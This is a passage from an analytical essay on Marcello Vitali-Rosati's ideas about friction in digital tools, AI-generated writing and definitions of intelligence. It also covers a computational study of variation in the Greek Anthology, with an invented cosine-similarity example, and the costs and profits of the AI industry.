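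These claims are hard to reconcile. If Word can standardise writing without proposing a single sentence, a program that proposes every sentence should be able to standardise it at least as much. He could reply that slick text isn't literature and so leaves literature unchanged, but then no amount of machine-written fiction could count as an impact, and his prediction would be safe only because of how he defines literature. Gefen leaves the matter more open in his *Sens public* article *Machines à écrire*. He asks whether a machine can reproduce literature's use of language, and whether literature might itself be a writing technology like any other.

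Some users do find the models' writing flat. In a January webinar, AFEF (2026), the French association for the teaching of French, presented comments on ChatGPT's fiction. Camille found it very hard to move the program away from a flat, traditional style, and complained that it used stereotyped images and ended every story with a moral or a clichéd happy ending. Joanna found its stories childish and undeveloped. The webinar also outlined an exploratory study in a creative-writing master's programme, where students spent a semester writing down their ideas about AI, generating texts with ChatGPT and choosing the best one before doing their own creative writing. Such comments are a reason to take the charge of uniformity seriously, but they come from a few people using one chatbot, and literature students are more likely than most people to dislike tidy endings.

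Other readers seem to like the results. Persico-Shammas (2026), in *LLM Creative Writing*, reports the *New York Times*'s claim that many people preferred the AI passages in a quiz that compared them with human ones. He chose the human passages every time because he felt their prose "sparkled on more than just the surface level". The quiz isn't a representative survey, since people chose whether to take it, and a preference between short passages is weak evidence about preferences in novels.

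Even solid evidence that readers prefer AI prose wouldn't refute Vitali-Rosati, because he is talking about texts that are pleasing and well structured but lack friction. It would give him some reason to explain who recognises friction, and how, if most readers don't miss it. Uniformity is easier to test, but it needs a different experiment, because a reader who sees one story can judge whether it is good but not whether the next hundred will resemble it. Researchers would have to give many people and several models the same prompts, measure how similar the stories within each group are, and collect readers' ratings separately, since the models could write stories that readers rate highly but that closely resemble one another.

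It also matters whether the slickness comes from the technology itself or from how companies design the product. Companies tune chatbots to be helpful to as many customers as possible, and could presumably tune one to be stranger. Vitali-Rosati himself describes the models as designed for utility, which suggests that the slickness comes from the product design.

### "It works well" as an argument in research

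He came closest to his book's main complaint in a blog post that November about AI in the humanities. In *Scientific rationality, human fuzziness, and trendy corporate logic*, Vitali-Rosati (2024) describes colleagues who use ChatGPT to transcribe handwriting or mark up texts and say it "works well". He thinks this is the wrong standard because science aims to understand the world, and a good result from a method nobody understands isn't scientific. He blames a corporate logic that rewards speed, productivity and extra lines on a CV.

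He gives three reasons why work done with a language model can't be scientific. The models behave partly at random, while an experiment should give the same result twice. Their commercial applications are opaque. And researchers use one application for everything, when they should build a method for each purpose. He doesn't object to studying the models, which he thinks could teach us a good deal about language.

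The argument about randomness is too broad, since it would also rule out random sampling and much of modern statistics. The argument about opacity is better, though a research team can avoid part of the problem by running an open model on its own machines. Handwriting is a difficult case for him. An editor can compare a transcription with the manuscript and count the errors, whoever or whatever made it, and nobody understands in detail how a human transcriber reads either. He is right that a chatbot's output doesn't help much if the aim is to learn how reading works. But for historians who need to search and study 10,000 letters, "it works well", with an error rate attached, seems like a good reason to use one.

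### When friction is expensive

The same distinction applies outside research. Most people use most tools for the sake of something else, and a broken tool takes time away from it. Some people can't do the activity at all without a working tool. A blind person who uses a screen reader, a program that speaks the text on the screen, can't treat an unlabelled button as an invitation to think, because it keeps her out. Intuitive design has also let people bank, write and call their families without learning how a computer works, and it isn't obvious that they would be freer if they had to learn first.

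Friction also burdens some people more than others. A professor with engineers on his team can do without a smartphone more easily than a courier who gets his work through an app.

Vitali-Rosati can accept a good deal of this. As Debouy reports it, his complaint is that we have sacrificed other considerations in the search for efficiency, not that efficiency has no value. He must want some tools to work, since his own team makes them, and a bug in one of them, Stylo, could lose an author's article. On this reading, he objects to treating "it works" as the end of the discussion. Screen reader users have an interest in that discussion, because developers who count a program as working when sighted people can use it are the ones who leave buttons unlabelled. This more moderate position is easier to defend than the title, but it makes bugs much less central, since people could also discuss what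 tools are for while the tools are running well.

### Gardens or regulation

A harder objection is that choosing one's own tools may do little to weaken the companies he wants people to escape. Sébastien Broca's *Pris dans la toile* (2025) draws on about a thousand French and American documents, including court rulings, press articles and tweets, to trace how the internet's libertarian ideals came to serve a few large firms. According to Alexandre's March 2026 review, *Les ruses de la raison numérique*, Broca argues that free-software tools, which their makers meant to limit the power of large organisations, became central to the big technology companies' business. Online rights groups feared censorship and repeatedly sided with the industry against regulators, helping to establish that code is speech and that hosts have only limited liability for what users post. Signal, Mastodon and Bluesky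 offered alternatives but did nothing to weaken the big firms.

Linux illustrates the problem, since Google built Android on it. A person who leaves Microsoft for Linux still uses software that other tech giants rely on and help to develop.

Alexandre admires the book but finds it fatalistic. He thinks Broca's focus on texts and court decisions makes the outcome look more inevitable than it was, and he points out that Kodak, Nokia, BlackBerry and Yahoo all once looked strong. He also doubts that "big tech" is homogeneous. In *Software actually*, Jaton similarly concludes from Paula Bialski's study of a navigation-software company in Berlin that big tech is only the most visible and noisy part of a much more diverse software world. This is awkward for Vitali-Rosati too, because he aims much of his criticism at the same few companies, but it also helps him, because it means there are more alternatives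 than people notice.

He would probably answer Broca that the aim was never to defeat the giants. He told the magazine *Usbek & Rica* that he didn't want to replace a digital "bad guy" with a "good guy", according to the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *Interview with Marcello Vitali-Rosati on Usbek&Rica*. "The idea is not to have one digital world, but to have several," he said. By that standard Mastodon is already a success, because it exists and people can use it.

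I think this answer works for individuals but fails for several of the book's examples. Patients don't choose the software that holds their health data, and employees rarely choose the system that manages their work. Even with excellent digital literacy, they are stuck with somebody else's choices. Laws on access to data, or rules that make hospitals and schools buy software with open formats, would do more for these people than a garden. Such rules could also make it easier to have several digital worlds, because people could move between them without losing their files. Citizens have to understand the issue well enough to demand these rules, so literacy still matters, but more for what people ask of governments than for which operating system they install.

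### Reception

Much of the book's publicity came from interviews with Vitali-Rosati. The Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *Interview with Marcello Vitali-Rosati on Autour de la question* (2024) points listeners to a programme on the French international radio station RFI. He also discussed the book with Peppe Cavallari at a Paris bookshop in June 2024 and with Bruno Guglielminetti on the podcast Mon Carnet that September.

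Debouy's review is favourable. She calls the essay provocative and stimulating and raises no objection to its argument. But she dislikes the publisher's use of inclusive spelling, which typically puts masculine and feminine endings into a single word, as in *lecteur·rice* for "reader". She finds it ugly and says it makes the French tedious to read. She would have preferred the publisher to follow the recommendations of the Académie française or the official government circular.

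Debouy's complaint about inclusive spelling is a small test of the book's argument. Inclusive spelling interrupts readers and draws their attention to the masculine default, a convention they can overlook in ordinary French. This is more or less what Vitali-Rosati wants a bug to do. Debouy agrees with him about software bugs, but she would rather read a text without such interruptions.

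## Artificial intelligence and the definition of intelligence

Vitali-Rosati thinks people call machines "intelligent" as loosely as they say that a tool "works". In *De l’intelligence artificielle aux modèles de définition de l’intelligence* (2024), an article in *Sens public*, he argues that researchers should write precise definitions of intelligence instead of trying to build supposedly intelligent systems. He wants many competing definitions and thinks the method would work equally well for love, intuition or any other concept.

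### Whatever machines haven't done yet

Vitali-Rosati begins from the premise that "artificial intelligence" refers to more than one thing. People use the term for a neural network that reads handwritten digits, for ChatGPT, and for expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have written down. Understanding one of these helps very little in understanding the others.

He argues that the label "artificial intelligence" gets its coherence from a worry about human superiority. In 1979 the writer Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. In this version, human intelligence is fixed and machines get closer to it. But Tesler said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which means that people keep redefining intelligence. Once a machine plays chess, they define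 intelligence as conversation, and once a machine converses, they define it as intention or feeling.

Vitali-Rosati thinks people have long defined themselves against animals, women, other peoples and automata. In *Miscellanea anthologica*, her introduction to the same journal issue, Verstraete (2024) finds this habit in Plato's *Statesman*, where a speaker remarks that if cranes could reason, they would probably divide living things into cranes and beasts, and put humans with the beasts.

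Alan Turing, whose 1950 article proposed testing machines by conversation, described objectors who grant that machines can do many things but insist that no machine will ever do X, such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Vitali-Rosati accuses such people of cheating in two ways. First, they generalise from the machines they know to all possible machines. A language model gets facts wrong because nobody built a notion of truth into it, but a national library's catalogue lists Proust's books correctly. Second, they leave X vague.

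He accuses John Searle of this vagueness. In Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are good, but the person understands nothing, so Searle concludes that following rules isn't enough for understanding. Vitali-Rosati objects that Searle describes the rules in detail but never defines understanding, and relies instead on readers' sense that they understand English. He argues that this reduces "meaning" to whatever the rules leave out.

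That complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute the essay. People could tell water from other clear liquids long before anyone could define it chemically, and Searle may likewise be able to recognize understanding without defining it. He needs only one clear case of right answers without understanding. To refute him, Vitali-Rosati would have to show that the case isn't clear, and pointing out the lack of a definition doesn't do that.

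### The definition inside ChatGPT

The next premise is that language models supply the kind of definition Searle left out. Training turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that occur around it in a huge body of text. A word's meaning is then its relation to all the other words. Vitali-Rosati traces this idea to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who treated language as a self-contained system.

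Current models refine the idea with a mechanism called attention, which Vitali-Rosati explains in his November 2024 blog post. Each word gets three more vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The model compares one word's query with the other words' keys, and the closer the match, the more of the other word's value it adds. In "the bank of the river", "river" can move the vector for "bank" away from the financial meaning.

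Vitali-Rosati calls this a good definition of meaning, without claiming that it is the right one, because it is formal and unambiguous. He says ChatGPT's ability to pass the Turing test demonstrates this, but a program that produced gibberish would be just as unambiguous. If passing the test demonstrates anything about the definition, it is that the definition captures something about how people use words, which is a claim about whether it is right.

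Vitali-Rosati then asks what definition of intelligence ChatGPT embodies. His rough answer is the ability to continue any series of words with another that is likely to follow, giving more weight to the important words and respecting the expectations and manners of a Western public. He mentions AI alignment, the problem of getting systems to act as people intend, only in passing, with a footnote on reinforcement learning. Neither the article nor the announcements of his later lectures discuss catastrophic risk.

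Vitali-Rosati thinks contemporary society prizes this sort of intelligence, although it is not at all rigorous and truth has no importance in it. This is hard to reconcile with his rule that a good definition is clear and formal while a bad one is vague and ideological. By his own account, ChatGPT's definition is formal and also suits an ideology he dislikes.

Vitali-Rosati's model of a good definition is Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by the degree to which a system's parts form a whole that is more than their sum. Tononi's preliminary finding was that complex neural networks aren't very conscious and some simpler technologies are more so. Vitali-Rosati takes this to suggest that handling language needn't involve consciousness. However, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would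 score higher than a human brain, and Tononi accepted this consequence. Many people would conclude that the theory doesn't measure what they mean by consciousness, even though its definition is still clear.

### Variation in the *Greek Anthology*

Vitali-Rosati's own test case is smaller. Ancient poets often rewrote a predecessor's epigram to show their skill, and scholars call the result a variation. The Literary Artificial Intelligence project, which he runs with Dominic Forest, Elsa Bouchard, Mathilde Verstraete and Yann Audin, tries to define variation precisely enough for a computer to apply the definition. Anthologia Graeca, the team's online edition, lists a Canadian research council grant for the project from 2022 to 2024.

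The corpus is the *Palatine Anthology*, a tenth-century Byzantine collection of about 4,000 epigrams written by more than 100 authors over some sixteen centuries. The classicist Sonya Tarán counted 120 groups of variations in it.

One group starts from epigram 6.13, the three brothers' dedication to Pan. At least six other epigrams rework it. About eight centuries later, Julian of Egypt wrote 6.12, which keeps the brothers' names, the god and the request for good hunting but changes the wording. Epigram 6.17 is harder to classify. In it, three courtesans dedicate toys to Aphrodite, each from the earnings of her own speciality. The characters, god and gifts are different, but the Greek closely follows the construction of 6.13 and turns it into a dirty joke. Because of such cases, the literary scholar Pierre Laurens distinguishes rhetorical, stylistic and paradigmatic variation.

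The first experiments in *Le projet Intelligence artificielle littéraire (IAL)* (Audin, Verstraete et al., 2024) used a French translation of book 6 and a vector space model, which represents each text as a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each number is the count of one word in the text.

Working from a translation can obscure similarities between texts. In Greek, 6.13 and 6.17 have nearly the same first line, including the verb. The French versions that Vitali-Rosati quotes use different verbs, so the brothers "ont consacré" their nets and the courtesans "offrent" their toys. One brother's name is also spelled "Cléitor" in 6.13 and "Cleitor" in 6.12, and a program that only compared spellings would count them as different words.

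The team has also tried tools for the Greek. The Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *IAL Workshop with Marianne Reboul* lists tests of a language model for ancient Greek, a program that matches passages across languages, and another that reduces words to their dictionary forms.

### A worked example

The usual way to compare two such vectors is cosine similarity:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

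The top line is the sum, over all words, of the two poems' counts multiplied together. Each length on the bottom line is the square root of the sum of that poem's squared counts. With word counts, the answer runs from 0, for poems that share no words, to 1, for poems that use the same words in the same proportions.

The figures below are invented. A is an original poem, B a close rewriting, C a parody and D an unrelated dedication of a sword to Ares.

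| Poem | three | net | Pan | toy | Aphrodite | sword | Ares | Similarity to A, words only | Similarity to A, words and structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

For A and B, the numerator is 1×1 + 2×1 + 1×1 = 4. The lengths are √6 and √3, so the similarity is 4/√18, or about 0.94.

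Suppose the program counts any score above 0.5 as a variation. If it compares only words, it accepts B but rejects the parody. The programmers might then add three structural features: a dedication formula, a list of three givers and a request in return. Each scores 2 if present. A, B and C have all three, and the parody now passes easily. But D has the formula and the request, so it passes too, at 0.52. This would be a serious problem in book 6, which is made up of dedications.

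### What the disagreements are for

Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities explains that Vitali-Rosati's team compares the algorithms' results with variations that philologists have identified in order to refine the philologists' definitions, not to discover new variations. The rejected parody and the accepted sword poem, which would simply be errors in a search tool, are therefore closer to the project's purpose.

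To classify the parody, they would have to decide whether a variation needs shared words or only a shared construction. For the sword poem, they would have to distinguish a variation from a *topos*, a stock theme that any poet might use. That question came up at the Reboul workshop, along with how to treat a variation of only part of an epigram and how much similarity is enough. A programmer has to settle these questions, which a reader can leave open, and set a numerical threshold for similarity. Vitali-Rosati acknowledges that this work loses time instead of saving it, which he considers normal for basic research.

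He contrasts it with earlier work that uses Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far the words of one text would have to move, in the space of word vectors, to become the words of another. Researchers could use this measure to find variations and then check whether a Hellenist would agree. He thinks this sets up a competition in which nobody has defined the human standard.

But his own test also relies on a human standard. He says the definition is "good", meaning clear, precise and unambiguous, if the algorithm finds the variations his team has identified. Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities goes further and describes an algorithm that identifies all of them "without fail" as one that will "understand" the concept. Two perfectly unambiguous but useless programs would pass this test. One answers yes to every one of the roughly eight million possible pairs of epigrams, and the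 other stores the team's list.

The obvious remedy is to count false alarms as well as misses, and to test the program on poems not used to write the definition. Vitali-Rosati's article gives no scores of either kind. A neural network that did well might still not help much, because its "definition" would be spread over millions of numbers that no philologist could interpret.

If the team succeeds with rules that people can read, its formal concept of "variation" may either capture the philologists' concept or replace it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued in 1950 that science often replaces concepts on purpose. Zoologists, for example, replaced the everyday concept of "fish", which could include whales, with a narrower one. Carnap wanted the new concept to be exact, simple, fruitful and reasonably similar to the old one. A formal "variation" could be a good replacement by these criteria.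 Vitali-Rosati's stated criteria cover only exactness, although he plainly hopes for fruitfulness too.

He could answer that there is no fixed concept to capture. He denies that concepts have essences, and he holds that "variation" emerges from the interaction of poems, code, machines and researchers, much as he holds elsewhere that matter thinks. But if the researchers can also revise their list whenever the program disagrees, they can always reach agreement eventually. They need some judgements that they can't revise. *Verse, Variation, and Meaning* (2026) describes a dataset for Byzantine book epigrams that could serve as a model. Annotators compared pairs of verses and graded how similar they were in meaning. Similarity of meaning isn't the same as variation, and the courtesans' poem would presumably score low, but a comparable set of independent judgements about variation could show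 whether the definition is wrong.

### Wonder, contempt and a wounded ego

Since the article, Vitali-Rosati has lectured more on people's reactions to AI. The Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *AI Webinar with Marcello Vitali-Rosati* (2025) announces a February talk on the mixture of astonishment at chatbots and disdain for what chatbots will supposedly never do.

In July 2025 he gave a conference lecture in Paris titled "Les êtres humains peuvent-ils penser ?" ("Can human beings think?"), which reverses Turing's question. Two conference programmes, Paris IAS's *DH@LLM* and SCAI's *DH@LLM*, give the date as 3 July, but his laboratory's calendar lists it as 4 July. The organisers described language models as "revolutionary tools for linguistic and cognitive augmentation", so his title was probably a provocation.

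The 2024 blog post suggests how he might answer the question. Vitali-Rosati reads Turing's test as a joke at humanity's expense, because if thinking means small talk, then of course a machine can do it. A child can speak without knowing how language works, whereas arithmetic takes explicit knowledge, which he considers the really intelligent part of us. On this view, humans can think but spend much of their time not thinking. He wonders why people get excited about a chatbot but not about a program that calculates the next solar eclipse.

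This ranking is open to his own criticism of the superiority game. He no longer places humans above machines, but he now places calculation above know-how without much argument. He also concedes that a child learns to speak from far less text than a language model needs, which is a reason to take know-how seriously.

On 29 June 2026, Vitali-Rosati lectured at Rouen on AI as a "narcissistic wound". Freud had said that Copernicus, Darwin and psychoanalysis each injured human self-love. According to the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *The Obsolescence of the Human*, Vitali-Rosati adds that humans may no longer be at the centre of their own language. He rejects both naïve fascination with the machine and hostility to it, because both overlook the human activity behind the chatbot: "unpaid labour, immense profits, and exponentially growing costs".

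"Unpaid" is accurate for most of the people whose writing trained the models and for users whose conversations help to improve them, but not for everyone. Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI were paid, though poorly. *Time* reported in 2023 that they earned less than $2 an hour. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated copies, about $3,000 a book. Lack of pay can't be the whole complaint, since school pupils helped with Vitali-Rosati's own *Greek Anthology*, presumably for nothing. They knew what they were working on, and anyone can use the result.

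Vitali-Rosati's theory of editorialization holds that persons are only results of a process, so he also has to explain how a company can owe them anything.

### Performance and intelligence

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October and formalized it the next day in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

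One reading is that the proof is strong evidence of intelligence. Specialists had worked on the problem for 35 years, so the models couldn't have copied the answer, and Lean checks a proof's logic, so fluent prose couldn't have hidden a mistake. If a mathematician had found the proof, nobody would have asked for a definition of intelligence before calling her intelligent.

Vitali-Rosati's approach gives another reading. Lean defines success exactly, as a proof that the checker accepts, and the models met that definition. This shows that they can prove a stated conjecture, but not that they can choose a worthwhile question or understand waves, unless someone first defines choosing well or understanding.

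The second reading is consistent, and it is useful when people generalise from one success to everything else. But it creates a problem for him. In 2024 he wrote that generative approaches produce stunning applications without advancing knowledge, and that they penalise the more scientific kinds of intelligence. A proof of an open conjecture is knowledge, and it has the rigour and verifiability he found missing in ChatGPT. His objection that nobody understands how the models reach their results also matters less here, because a checked proof is correct regardless of how it was found.

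The two readings imply different results on new tasks. If systems succeed only where somebody has supplied a way to check the answers, "fit to a definition" describes them well. If they also do well on problems that nobody specified in advance, critics can keep using that description only by writing a new definition after each success. That would repeat Tesler's moving target, whose flaws Vitali-Rosati has already explained.

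### Which costs are growing?

His claim that costs are growing exponentially seems to contradict the best-known recent figures. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

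Those figures are for repeating the same work, while total spending has risen. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts the chipmaker's quarterly revenue at $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, with about 93% coming from data centres. Most of that revenue is a cost to the companies building AI. One doubling is consistent with an exponential trend but doesn't establish one.

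Total spending on AI can rise while prices fall, because people buy much more when the price drops. If spending doubles while the price of a fixed level of performance falls to a thirteenth, the money buys 26 times as much at that level. In practice, companies also spend it on training and running better models. Epoch's estimate counts against Vitali-Rosati if he means the cost of getting a given answer from a chatbot. Nvidia's sales support him if he means what society spends on AI as a whole. He probably means society's total spending, since he lists these costs among what the chatbot hides.

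The "immense profits" are real too, though a chatbot user might expect to find them at OpenAI rather than at Nvidia, which made $65.3 billion in net income that quarter. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in its third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so it spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it earned.
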